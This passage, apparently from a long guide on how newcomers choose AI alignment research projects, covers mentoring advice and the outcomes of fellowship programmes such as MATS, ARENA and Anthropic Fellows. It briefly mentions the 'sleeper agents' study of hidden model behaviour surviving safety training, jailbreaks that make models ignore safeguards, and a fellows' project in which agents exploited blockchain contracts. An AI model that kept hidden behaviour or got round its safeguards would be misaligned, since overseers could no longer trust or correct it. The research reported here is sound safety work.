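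Many of his projects mix the two. He chose to work on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards, because he expected successful attacks to do serious harm soon. But he used experiments to choose between training the model to resist attacks, monitoring its behaviour and examining its internal activity. He leans towards bottom-up work just after a more capable model is released, when many easy things are still untried. Some questions need thought first. His team's "sleeper agents" study found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model. The design came partly from a week his colleague Evan Hubinger spent thinking about which failures would be worth demonstrating.

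Before committing to a larger project, Perez often writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends them to people whose views on AI safety he respects. Often the most useful comment is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. He also worries if each round of experiments would take more than a day, or if the first result would take a month of preparation.

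An interviewer asked Perez whether this method works only for someone with good intuitions about alignment. He said he didn't think his were especially strong, but he knows roughly which areas people consider relevant and has colleagues who are drawn to interesting problems. A newcomer working alone has neither advantage. Perez warns that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for juniors unless a mentor gives them a good direction or tells them whether their own is well motivated.

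Perez also tells most junior researchers to work on one project at a time. Every project takes a fixed amount of time each week for meetings, reading and remembering how the code works, and newcomers need more of this time because they know less of the field. He guesses that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves close to nothing, and that one who spends 30 hours gets about ten useful ones. By that estimate, a researcher working 40 hours a week would get about 20 useful hours from a single project but almost none if she split her time evenly between two.

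Someone with a single project can easily lose sight of better ones. Perez describes a common trap in which a project keeps making some progress but never produces a clear result. He advises juniors to keep discussing other ideas and perhaps write a two-page version of one that excites people. If it looks better than the current project, they can pause for a week to test it. Perez made a similar switch himself. He had been paying people to write test questions for language models, which took about a week per round and only a fifth of his time. He then spent a weekend getting a language model to write them, which worked so well that he dropped his main project.

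### Leads and contributors

How far a newcomer can safely rely on her mentor to choose her project depends on the job she wants. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, distinguishes research leads, who generate research agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide that adapts Shah's scheme, calls the helpers "contributors". Employers expect leads mainly to choose good projects and contributors mainly to execute them quickly, but each needs some of the other's skill, and the guide gives a rough level for each skill.

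| Role | Research taste | Knowledge of alignment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Empirical lead | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Theoretical lead | Extremely strong | Strong | A little, if any |

The table has no row for theoretical contributors because, according to the guide, only one organisation was known to hire them. Someone who wants a career in work like Project C therefore has few junior jobs to learn in and has to act as a lead almost from the start.

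In empirical work, future leads and contributors can start in much the same way, by learning basic deep learning and replicating papers, but their needs then differ. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* treats replications as essential for contributors but only useful for leads, with the reverse true of research experience. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* recommends that future contributors join a great team as research engineers, because they will learn execution faster there than in a PhD. It recommends PhDs for people who want to lead their own research direction, and lists the ability to develop and evaluate ideas among the field's main shortages.

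A newcomer who wants to be a contributor therefore loses little if her mentor makes all the large decisions. Project B could suit her well if she also learns a moderate amount about alignment. A newcomer who wants to become a lead has more reason to prefer Project A and to ask for a say in which extension she attempts.

### What mentors value and what they add

For *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*, Akash asked seven current and former MATS mentors what had made their most promising fellows stand out and what most fellows lacked. Akash was surprised that mentors often mentioned social skills, mental health and motivation among their first three points. Many fellows became discouraged when their first one or two directions failed, while the most promising stayed curious without a clear direction. When promising fellows got stuck, they read something related, emailed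 a researcher or found another fellow who could help, which saved their mentors time.

Mentors also wanted fellows to have a concrete understanding of AI risk and to get to the point in meetings, and some valued experience with language models. Some thought that understanding the risk took long conversations with people who already understood it, along with attempts to solve problems, while others thought it took a lot of time thinking alone. One said there was no good substitute for working closely with a mentor.

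When Akash asked junior researchers, they worried more about not being clever enough or not having a doctorate. One reader suspected that the mentors were being polite, since most of the qualities they named go along with being clever. Akash had listened for polite substitutes, such as "better judgement" or "better research taste", and rarely heard them. Selection may explain part of the pattern, because the mentors were describing people already admitted to MATS, who may have differed more in persistence than in ability. The mentors may also have said little about taste because they were supplying it themselves.

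Nanda's account of mentoring fits that explanation. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make. A mentor can suggest a project, which lets the newcomer postpone the hardest skill, and can help her decide which experiment to run next. In *My Research Process*, he says better prioritisation is one of the main ways he adds value. A mentor also points her to earlier work, challenges her results, notices skills she didn't know she lacked and can vouch for her later.

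Nanda considers pressure to pivot one of the most valuable things he gives his MATS fellows. Suppose that by week 6 of Project A the newcomer has spent two weeks adjusting a probe that detects misleading omissions barely better than chance, and she keeps thinking of new adjustments to try. A mentor who has watched other projects stall like this can tell her to stop and write up the failure, or to change the question. If that saves her four weeks, it saves a third of the project's time.

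Meetings with a mentor can also help newcomers develop research taste faster. Nanda advises them to write down their questions beforehand, predict the mentor's answers, and discuss any that surprise them. A newcomer who brings three questions a week for 12 weeks can compare her judgment with her mentor's 36 times, whereas a three-month project she chose herself might test it only once. However, the comparisons only teach her to predict her mentor, who may be wrong.

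### Whether ideas or execution are scarce

A commenter on Perez's interview argued that nobody should copy his way of choosing projects. As the commenter understood it, Perez starts from whatever seems quick and easy and pays attention to what other people talk about. The commenter expected this to produce publications reliably but make almost no difference, because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway and such work rarely changes how people think or what they build.

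Perez acknowledged that his approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and told people not to follow his advice on choosing projects if they don't like his research. He thinks some existing agendas are fairly promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast, capable team could double the good work on one. He said his approach doesn't suit anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already get more work than they deserve. He also sometimes works backwards from a problem, as in the sleeper agents study. He suspected that the real disagreement was about whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out.

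People could check both views. If execution is scarce, promising questions should go unanswered for years, and an extra team should produce results that others soon rely on. If ideas are scarce, similar papers should appear close together, and extra teams should add papers without changing anyone's plans. Suppose a mentor listed ten open questions in 2024. If eight were still unanswered two years later, and the two answers had changed how developers test models, execution would look scarce. If groups had answered all ten, several of them twice, and no developer had done anything differently, the commenter would have the better case.

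Neither side offered a count like this, but Perez said that people often discuss an area of alignment for a long time without anyone running an experiment. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he adds that someone else almost never publishes the same work first, because so few people work on the same problems. If he is right, that weakens the claim that others would have done his projects anyway, but it doesn't show that the results changed what anyone builds. The answer may also differ between agendas, since one may have good questions that nobody is working on while another has too many people working on minor ones.

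If the field lacks people who can execute ideas, a mentor's project can give a newcomer both useful training and a reasonable chance of direct impact. If it lacks good ideas, she would be practising a skill the field already has plenty of, on work that matters little, although she could still use that skill later on a better idea. Before accepting a project, she can read her prospective mentor's recent papers and ask herself whether she would have been glad to produce them.

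### How mentors' interests and judgement can go wrong

Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers, or have research taste that is poor or badly suited to interpretability. A famous author doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, either. Nanda is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

Some supervisors are excellent researchers who have never considered AI risk. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* advises people seeking research experience to choose a topic that interests their supervisor, because they will get more feedback, and not to worry about whether it helps with alignment. A student who follows this advice may learn to do good research, but nobody is judging the project's impact. The guide also warns that people who spend a couple of years building skills, even at companies that claim to focus on safety,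 may never move on to more valuable alignment work.

A mentor may also want help with their own research. In The Jackson Laboratory's *7 qualities to look for in a scientific mentor* (2015), the biologist Steven Munger recalls that some senior scientists during his training treated trainees as technicians whose job was to support the senior scientist's research and funding, while others hoped their trainees would surpass them.

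A well-meaning alignment mentor can drift towards the first kind, because newcomers can most easily offer fast, dependable execution. Perez says he generally steers people towards work that matches their skills. That helps the project, but it could leave a newcomer who already programs well doing most of the programming, with little practice at what she finds hard. She may also hesitate to tell her mentor that the project seems pointless if she will need a reference from them.

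Critics worry most that a newcomer whose mentor and managers made every choice could later become a lead with little practice at choosing questions. Nanda says beginners can rely on a mentor's priorities at first but must eventually learn to set their own. He notes that this is harder in companies, where managers often set the agenda.

She can find out some of this in advance by speaking privately to a supervisor's students, as Nanda suggests. Nanda also suggests choosing a supervisor with time to spare over a more famous one. Perez thinks people can learn a great deal from a mentor with strong and controversial views, even if they end up disagreeing. Some of his collaborators left after deciding they disliked his way of doing research, and discovered what they wanted to work on instead.

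### Leaving some decisions to the newcomer

Mentors can guide a project without making every decision. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez asks collaborators to follow each set of results with a prioritised list of proposed next steps. They have usually looked at the results most closely, and his reactions help them learn to choose better. He advises juniors to accept a senior colleague's general direction and explore the choices within it, such as which method is most likely to work. He rates most highly the people whose weekly proposals are better than his own and who can find important questions without him.

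Perez doesn't give a timetable for handing over these decisions, but Project A could use the following one. In weeks 1 to 4 the mentor specifies the replication. In weeks 5 to 8 the newcomer proposes each test of the probe, and the mentor approves it or explains what is wrong. From week 9 she decides what to test and when to stop, and the mentor steps in only to prevent a serious waste of time. She finishes by writing a two-page plan for her next project, which the mentor criticises but doesn't rewrite.

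The newcomer should also be able to explain why her current project exists. Nanda recommends that people regularly restate a mentor's view in their own words and ask for corrections. If she writes the motivation section of the project plan herself, her mentor can see whether she understands what the work is for, and she may find that the mentor's reasons don't convince her. Writing that section directly addresses Akash's sixth trap, working on a senior researcher's agenda without knowing how it would help.

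MATS also pairs each fellow with a research manager, who can question a plan without having designed it. *About my Job*, by a manager who worked in London in 2025, describes challenging fellows' plans, conclusions and theories of change. The manager found that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow into unproductive work, such as experiments that reveal nothing. Managers don't always need to understand the technical details to help, because they can ask about priorities and uncertainties. But this manager finds it hard to push back, and some fellows get little more than a short weekly check on their progress. Mentors still provide most of the research guidance, so a manager who notices that a project has no clear purpose may be unable to do much about it.

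## What fellowship programmes require and what their results show

Fellowship programmes fix how long participants work, which projects they can choose from and what they have to finish. They decide this for dozens of people before any of them arrives, whereas a mentor makes many of the same decisions for one newcomer week by week. Most programmes promise both learning and results. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives both skill-building and "direct high impact" as benefits of the same 12 weeks. The programmes differ in how much of each they ask for.

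### What each programme asks for

ARENA, a course in the machine-learning skills that safety research needs, comes closest to pure training. Its eighth edition ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and testing language models, then a final week on small capstone projects. ARENA sets the exercises for the taught weeks, and participants do many of them in pairs. Because the skills are equally useful for general AI development, ARENA selects applicants partly for how likely they are to pursue safety instead. It also selects for technical aptitude, especially in Python. The interpretability week covers probes, so the newcomer could learn much of the technique for Project A there.

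SPAR and AI Safety Camp run part-time projects that people can do alongside a job or a degree. The 11th camp ran online from January to April 2026, and AI Safety Camp (2025) invited people to join teams on projects the organisers had already selected. Whoever proposes a project leads it, and the camp expects leads to work at least ten hours a week. Over 14 weeks, that minimum comes to 140 hours, just over a quarter of the newcomer's 500. The camp accepts an unusually wide range of work, including efforts to stop AI development, and one project in the 11th edition set out to create a YouTube channel. According to AI Safety Camp, every project has a plausible theory of change under some reasonable assumptions. These assumptions differ between projects, so the organisers encourage applicants to decide which ones they believe.

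MATS, which pays newcomers to do research with a mentor, describes its purpose as solving the talent bottleneck in alignment and security research. It offers fellows in its winter 2027 programme $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals (MATS, 2026). Applicants choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and fellows choose a project in consultation with their mentor. MATS asked its summer 2024 fellows to write a research plan of two to five pages describing their project and justifying their choice, partly so that they would examine the project's theory of change critically (*Research Plan*, 2024). Alumni graded the winter 2023–24 fellows' plans, and MATS reported a median score of 76 out of 100.

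The Anthropic Fellows Program places newcomers closest to a company that builds leading AI systems. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, each of whom would produce a paper as first or joint first author. The programme now lasts four months and aims for a public output, such as a paper. According to Anthropic's latest call for applications, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentors. Fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems. For the safety projects, Anthropic looks for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks and would be interested in a full-time job at the company.

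| Programme | Length | Who chooses the project | Role of a theory of change | What participants produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Staff set the exercises in the taught weeks | Not among the selection criteria | Completed exercises and a one-week capstone |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, part-time | Leads propose, organisers select, others join | Organisers vouch for a plausible one | A team project |
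| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | Fellow and mentor, within the mentor's agenda | Fellows examined theirs in the 2024 research plan | Research, with a plan and a presentation in earlier cohorts |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full-time | Mentors pitch, fellows choose and shape | Not among the listed criteria; projects follow company priorities | A public output, such as a paper |

In the three research programmes, someone more experienced has judged a project's likely impact before the newcomer sees it. MATS does this when it selects mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, but the programme expected to have 80. MATS wanted to choose mentors based on experts' opinions of research directions. A fellow who picks a project only for what it will teach is therefore still picking from a list that experts have filtered for impact. She is unlikely to end up in Project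 B by accident, but she also gets less practice at telling useful directions from useless ones. The research plan gives her some of that practice, because she has to justify her choice.

### What the programmes count as success

None of the programmes measures its effect on risk, and some use measures that don't quite match their own aims. MATS aims to relieve a shortage of talent. By early 2026, it advertised 446 fellows, more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security. The employment figure is relevant to that aim, but it would be the same if every fellow had taken a job that an equally good applicant also wanted. Employers say they mainly lack experienced people who can lead research, and a count of junior hires does not show whether MATS is producing any.

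AI Safety Camp aims to ensure that future AI systems are either reasonably safe or not built. The main outside evaluation was based on the number of new researchers the camp had produced, which is easier to measure. Anthropic's programme began with the aims of speeding up safety research and developing talent. The company reports how many fellows published and how many it hired, and gives a few examples of useful work. It says it has helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

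MATS also asks mentors to rate their fellows on four scales. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* lists these as domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". The page is part of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data from May 2026. The analysis estimates that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in the ratings. It is therefore hard to tell from a high score whether a fellow has learned to choose good questions or only to answer her mentor's.

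### ARENA's before-and-after ratings

ARENA has the most detailed evidence on learning. The 26 people who completed the eighth course rated their own skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last. Their average rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. Their confidence in particular tasks often rose more, for example from 3.3 to 7.9 for building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent.

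These ratings measure confidence, and people may feel more capable than they are after five intensive weeks on a subject. They may also have misjudged themselves at the start. When ARENA asked, most participants thought their first ratings had been broadly accurate, but a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate their gains. The first ratings were lower than the previous course's, even though this was ARENA's most competitive intake. ARENA suspects that doctoral students from other fields were more aware of what they did not know. If so, a 3 from one person may describe the same ability as a 5 from another. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test on the last day would be much better evidence.

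Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, and their answers for the four taught weeks add up to 9.6 weeks. They thought reinforcement learning would have taken 3.3 weeks but the material on testing language models only 1.3, so the course barely saved them time there. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Without the five weeks at ARENA, someone like that may have learned very little.

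The career results are weaker than they first appear. Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, and the course had led to two of those processes. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", though neither person had yet been placed. Of the rest, eight were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field. ARENA describes these results as an exceptional return. Eighteen of the 26 said their goals had shifted at least partly, and average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7, which is a stronger sign that the course affected careers.

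### Where fellows go next

The most complete public survey of MATS alumni dates from 2024 and covers the first four programmes. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 replied (46%). Among respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% is close to the 80% that MATS later advertised. But "independent" covers people living on short grants as well as established researchers. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that they would make a difference.

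The true share would be 36% if none of the roughly 85 alumni who did not reply worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the share is probably below 78%, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. For 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is limited evidence of the programme's effect because it includes people who answered only "possibly". Only 8% said that MATS had made their publication much better.

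Respondents credited the programme with both kinds of career capital: 49% said it had helped their job applications by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% by giving them credentials that employers could recognise. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. They mentioned improved skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. According to the page's summary, connections and credentials dominate and skills were named less often. That fits these numbers only if the other three categories are combined. The page's text and table also give different figures for how many alumni work at AI safety organisations, so its employment figures deserve little weight.

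Some alumni thought attending MATS had drawbacks for them. One thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder and the pace slower. Another, who had since learned machine learning at ARENA, would rather have attended MATS a year later. These are just two people, but their accounts suggest that a mentored project teaches more to someone who already has the basic skills, as we would expect from Nanda's sequence of stages.

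Many fellows still worry about publication after the programme ends. Over 60% of the winter 2023–24 cohort still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, and MATS reported 75% for another cohort. Twelve weeks may be enough to do some research but not to get it written, reviewed and published.

Anthropic's figures are higher, but they have changed from one announcement to the next. According to a posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers (the original goal was a paper from every fellow) and over 40% had received full-time offers. In a later posting, Anthropic attributes the 80% to one earlier cohort and gives a range of 25 to 50% for offers. In its latest announcement, it reports that over 65% of the more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows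 joined the company full-time to work on safety. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since producing a paper differs from publishing one and receiving an offer differs from accepting it. The newest fellows have also had less time to publish.

AI Safety Camp takes many more people for much less time each, and its results look correspondingly modest. An independent evaluator, who invited the organisers to comment, concluded that such a short programme for newcomers contributes mainly by bringing in researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. From a survey and from tracking participants, the evaluator estimated that 5 to 10% of them plausibly became AI safety researchers. In its funding appeal for the 11th camp, AI Safety Camp planned to support more than 150 people, of whom about 8 to 15 will become researchers if the estimate still holds. MATS and Anthropic report far larger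 shares, but their headline figures include people who would have entered the field anyway, whom the evaluator tried to exclude.

### Why the figures do not show what a programme adds

Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows work on AI safety a year after it ends. The programme added 10 percentage points if 70% of them would have done so anyway, and 50 points if only 30% would have. None of these programmes has published the rate for similar people who did not take part, so their placement rates alone don't show how much difference they made.

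The first figure could easily be high, because programmes choose people who are already likely to succeed. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. According to *MATS fellow selection*, an applicant's publication record is among the most consistent signals of how well they will do later. Fellows who publish after the programme had therefore often published before it.

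Several programmes can also count the same success. Eight of the 26 participants in the eighth ARENA course came from AI safety work or another fellowship. If the newcomer takes ARENA's course, spends 12 weeks at MATS, becomes an Anthropic fellow and then gets a job, all three programmes can include her in their results.

A better comparison is possible between the people who only just got into MATS and those near the top of its waiting list, which had about 63 people after MATS made its offers in summer 2026. The two groups are probably similar, and the unsigned analysis suggests that the ranking is far from exact. In three earlier cohorts, everything MATS knew from fellows' applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped people get in but were almost unrelated to those ratings.

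MATS could follow its 120 fellows and the 63 people on its waiting list for two years and compare them. If 80% of the fellows and only 60% of the waiting list ended up in safety work, the gap would be about 2.8 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. A gap of ten points would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts to detect it. The comparison would still slightly overstate the programme's benefit, because the people MATS ranked higher may be better. It would also understate the benefit to some extent if people on the waiting list found places in similar programmes. Even so, it would be much more informative than another survey of alumni.

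### What fellows' research has changed

The evidence on direct impact consists mostly of examples. The clearest comes from Anthropic, where one fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The method uses a handful of successful attacks to block the whole class they belong to. Anthropic says the work became a key component of the safeguards it uses when deploying its more dangerous models.

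If that account is right, this first project got through most of the steps in a theory of change. The method worked, and the people responsible for a real system noticed it and changed what they did. It helped that the fellow's mentor worked for the company that needed the method. If a well-placed mentor raised the newcomer's chance of being noticed from 5% to 50%, her estimate for Project A would rise from 0.025 to 0.25 microdooms, even if the research were no better.

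Two fellows worked with Anthropic staff to release open-source software for attribution graphs, diagrams that partly reveal the internal steps a model takes to produce an output. Researchers outside the company can use it to trace these steps in supported models, change individual features and see how the output changes. The technique has since spread to ARENA, which added attribution graphs to its interpretability week in 2026, but it is unclear how much the fellows' release contributed to this.

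Both examples come from the organisation that ran the programme, which naturally chose its best ones. Other work on its list has a less certain effect. Fellows built agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic describes this as proof that AI systems can now carry out such attacks at a profit. The finding could prompt people to improve their defences, or it could encourage attackers.

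MATS's citation counts roughly show how unevenly influence is spread among its fellows. Its 150 or so papers average about 49 citations each. The programme also reports an h-index of 37, which means that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each and the rest have no more than 37. At least three-quarters of the papers are therefore below the average, and a minority attract most of the attention. This fits Ngo's view that research is heavy-tailed. It also suggests that a typical fellow should not expect others to rely on her paper, even if the programme as a whole produces several papers that they do rely on. Since most citations come from other researchers, they are weak evidence of whether anyone built a safer system.

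Fellows sometimes have more influence through their later work than through the papers they write during the programme. In the 2024 survey, one respondent said that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. If so, its founding may matter more than many of the papers. The founding counts towards *L* because it came from what people gained at the programme, not from a finding they made there.

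### Does MATS teach people how to do research?

In 2023, when the programme was still called SERI MATS, a critic complained in an open letter that its seminars barely touched on the philosophy and methods of science. Alignment has few settled methods, the critic argued, so independent researchers need to be exceptionally good at judging what counts as evidence and which questions to ask. University students can learn this from their supervisors over several years, but fellows have only a few months, so the critic thought the programme should teach it directly.

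MATS replied that it had run research strategy workshops the previous winter, provided staff to discuss strategy with fellows one to one, and planned more workshops for the summer. It leaves mentors the final say over projects. The critic welcomed the reply but said that little of what MATS described had been visible from outside, and still wanted more seminars. Elsewhere, MATS described training fellows in breadth (such as reviewing literature and noticing gaps), in depth (such as testing hypotheses), and in working out which dangers a project addresses.

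The two sides were partly talking about different careers. The critic accepted that people who join a team with a clear agenda need these skills less, and preparing people for such teams is one of the programme's aims. The complaint therefore matters little for future contributors, while future leads have more reason to share it. The later requirement to justify a project in writing partly addresses it.

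The critic also objected to fellows who choose interpretability experiments at random instead of testing a theory's predictions. Another participant replied that many fellows take projects from one of Nanda's lists of open problems to build skills, and that students in older sciences become serious researchers by spending years on toy problems no serious researcher would work on. The strength of this defence depends on what fellows do afterwards. The surveys record where alumni work, but not whether they have moved on to harder questions.

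### Are the programmes too closed?

Another criticism is that the programmes belong to a small community that checks its own work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that a close circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds both MATS and ARENA. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. The article also reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language. They say trainees in mechanistic interpretability don't engage with the established conferences and so tend to reinvent known methods.

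Reinventing a method may not harm a newcomer's training, but an expert who reads her paper will think less of her. If her mentor and the other fellows have all read the same things, they might not notice the duplication before she publishes.

The programmes' own reports give some support to both sides. ARENA advertises through fairly narrow channels because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. The most useful reference for a MATS applicant is one from an AI safety organisation. Yet 12 of the 26 people on the eighth ARENA course held or were studying for doctorates, and the group included specialists in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. MATS says that about 10% of its fellows are postdoctoral researchers and that it would like more. Both programmes do admit outsiders, but neither reports how often people outside the AI safety community review the resulting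 research.

### Do the programmes mainly supply AI companies?

ARENA's selection criteria reflect the risk that people who learn to train and test language models could take jobs making the models more capable. Critch's warning about falsely reassuring outsiders could also apply to safety jobs at AI companies.

Few MATS alumni have said that they work on capabilities. In the main results of the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) did, and two later replies brought the total to three out of 74. Two of the three said their jobs included pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, at Anthropic. The third worked on start-ups intended to improve safety. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies in any role, MATS could not say. Those on company safety teams had mostly ticked the box for alignment work. The organisers promised to find out where each person had gone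 and publish the results separately. The 80% figure in the programme's later advertising still combines company jobs with all the others.

Anthropic's programme is partly meant to recruit for the company. Anthropic expects applicants to be interested in working there, and it reports that more than a third of past fellows now do so in safety roles. This helps newcomers who want such a job, but it also gives them a reason to choose projects Anthropic will like, and perhaps to avoid ones that would embarrass it.

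In 2026 Anthropic extended the programme beyond safety, and it now also recruits fellows in reinforcement learning and in machine-learning systems and performance. The reinforcement-learning projects may include building training environments for safety-related tasks and environments that make the company's Claude models more capable in a fellow's own area of expertise. The second kind is closer to Project B than to Project A, so a fellow who chose it for the training has reason to apply the same five-question test. Anthropic openly calls such projects "capabilities-focused" in its posting and is working on separate applications for them.

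## Do skills carry over, and do first topics persist?

A newcomer who chooses Project B for the training expects to use her new skills in later alignment work and to change subject without losing much. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether practice at one task helps with another. Several large studies of scientific careers measure what happens to scientists who change subject.

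### Near and far transfer

Transfer means using a skill learned on one kind of task in a different kind. Psychologists call it near transfer when the two tasks are very similar, and far transfer when they share little more than a general principle. If the newcomer learns to find the cause of an unstable training run in Project B and later does the same for an alignment team, that is near transfer. If choosing which efficiency trick to try made her better at choosing which safety question to study, that would be far transfer.

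Practice often improves performance on similar tasks (near transfer) but rarely on very different ones (far transfer). In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who had practised judging the areas of rectangles improved much less at judging other shapes and sizes. They concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether chess, music or memory training makes people better at school subjects or reasoning. The benefits nearly vanished when the comparison group also did something engaging.

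People can also know a useful principle and fail to apply it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About a tenth of students found it unaided. About three in ten found it when they had just read a story about a general who split his army and sent it down several roads to attack a fortress. When students were told that the story might help, about three-quarters solved the problem. In later experiments, students did better without a hint if they had first compared two stories that used the same principle.

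Results from puzzles and school lessons are only a rough guide to research, which people practise for years. But the newcomer can easily apply the last finding. After Project B, she could compare a bug she found there with one from an alignment experiment and write down what they have in common, which would make her more likely to recognise a similar bug later.

### How far each research skill probably travels

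Nobody has measured how well each skill from a first project carries over to later work. The table's estimates are based on how much Project B has in common with later work on detecting deception.

| Skill | Probable reach | What she keeps from Project B | What she still has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Long, within machine learning | Reproducing a fault on a small scale and changing one thing at a time | Faults peculiar to probes, such as data that gives the answer away |
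| Writing | Fairly long | Stating a claim precisely and plotting the evidence for it | Which objections alignment readers will raise |
| Experimental design | Medium | Fair comparisons, repeated runs, separate test data | How to measure something that has no agreed score |
| Problem choice | Short | A sense of what experiments cost and when to stop | Which questions matter for risk |
| Knowledge of one method | Short | Whatever she knows about methods that the new team also uses | Nearly everything else |

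Experimental design carries over less well than it might seem to. In Project B the benchmark defines success, so the newcomer never has to ask whether the score measures the right thing. In Project A, asking that question is a large part of the work. If most of the false statements in her data happen to contain the word "not", a probe could reach 95% accuracy by detecting negation, and she would have to suspect this before she could test for it. Problem choice probably carries over least of the general skills. This fits Nanda's doubts about research taste from other fields, although he hopes that experienced researchers will learn faster than complete beginners.

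Which project is better can depend on the mix of skills Project B teaches. In the earlier example, Project A was worth 7.2 units to her later alignment work, so Project B, which teaches 10 units, is better only if she can use more than 72% of them. Suppose 7 of the 10 units are debugging and work in a shared codebase, of which she can use 90%, and the other 3 are knowledge of one benchmark and its tricks, of which she can use 20%. Project B is then worth 6.9 units, slightly less than Project A. If the split is 8 and 2, Project B is worth 7.6, more than Project A. She could therefore ask the benchmark team how much of her time she would spend on engineering that any large training project needs.

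### When a method goes out of fashion

Knowledge of one method can lose its value even for someone who stays in alignment. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler components, are a recent example. In September 2025 Nanda thought the fad for incremental papers on them was nearly over, and he no longer expected them to transform the field.

He still thinks the tool is useful, particularly for investigating a strange behaviour when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. His list of essential techniques for beginners still includes "using sparse autoencoders", with a note that they only need to write code that uses one, not train one. Someone who had spent 2024 adjusting the design would therefore have lost much of the value of knowing which adjustments work, but could still train a neural network, compare it fairly with a simpler method and interpret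 what it finds.

New kinds of model can have the same effect. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Most interpretability techniques examine a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model's answer depends on thousands of passes, with a word chosen partly at random after each. Nanda thinks many existing methods need a major rethink as a result.

Newcomers are especially exposed to fads because they learn the field from its published papers, which still describe the old method as promising. Nanda often sees them working on topics he considers exhausted. His view of sparse autoencoders is one researcher's opinion, and he tells readers to pursue a direction he criticises if they believe in it. Whether or not he is right, a beginner can limit the risk by learning to use a popular tool in a week or two and spending the rest of her time on a question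 that would still matter if the tool fell out of favour.

### Whether people stay with their first topic

Scientists often leave the topic of their first research project. In *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, Horlings and Gurney (2012) traced the publications of 43 condensed matter physicists, grouping papers that shared title words and references. As doctoral students, the physicists each worked on one problem, often unrelated to their later research. As postdoctoral researchers, they entered several new areas and dropped those that yielded little. Their interests were much more stable once they became professors.

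Established researchers usually add topics and rarely replace them all. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) compares what academics in American-style tenure systems worked on before and after they got tenure. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped at least one old one, but nearly all kept at least one earlier topic.

These results are reassuring for a newcomer who starts with deception probes and later wants to study something else in alignment. They are less reassuring about Project B. Horlings and Gurney's sample included only people who had become condensed matter physicists, so it could capture changes of topic within that field but excluded anyone who trained in it and left for another field.

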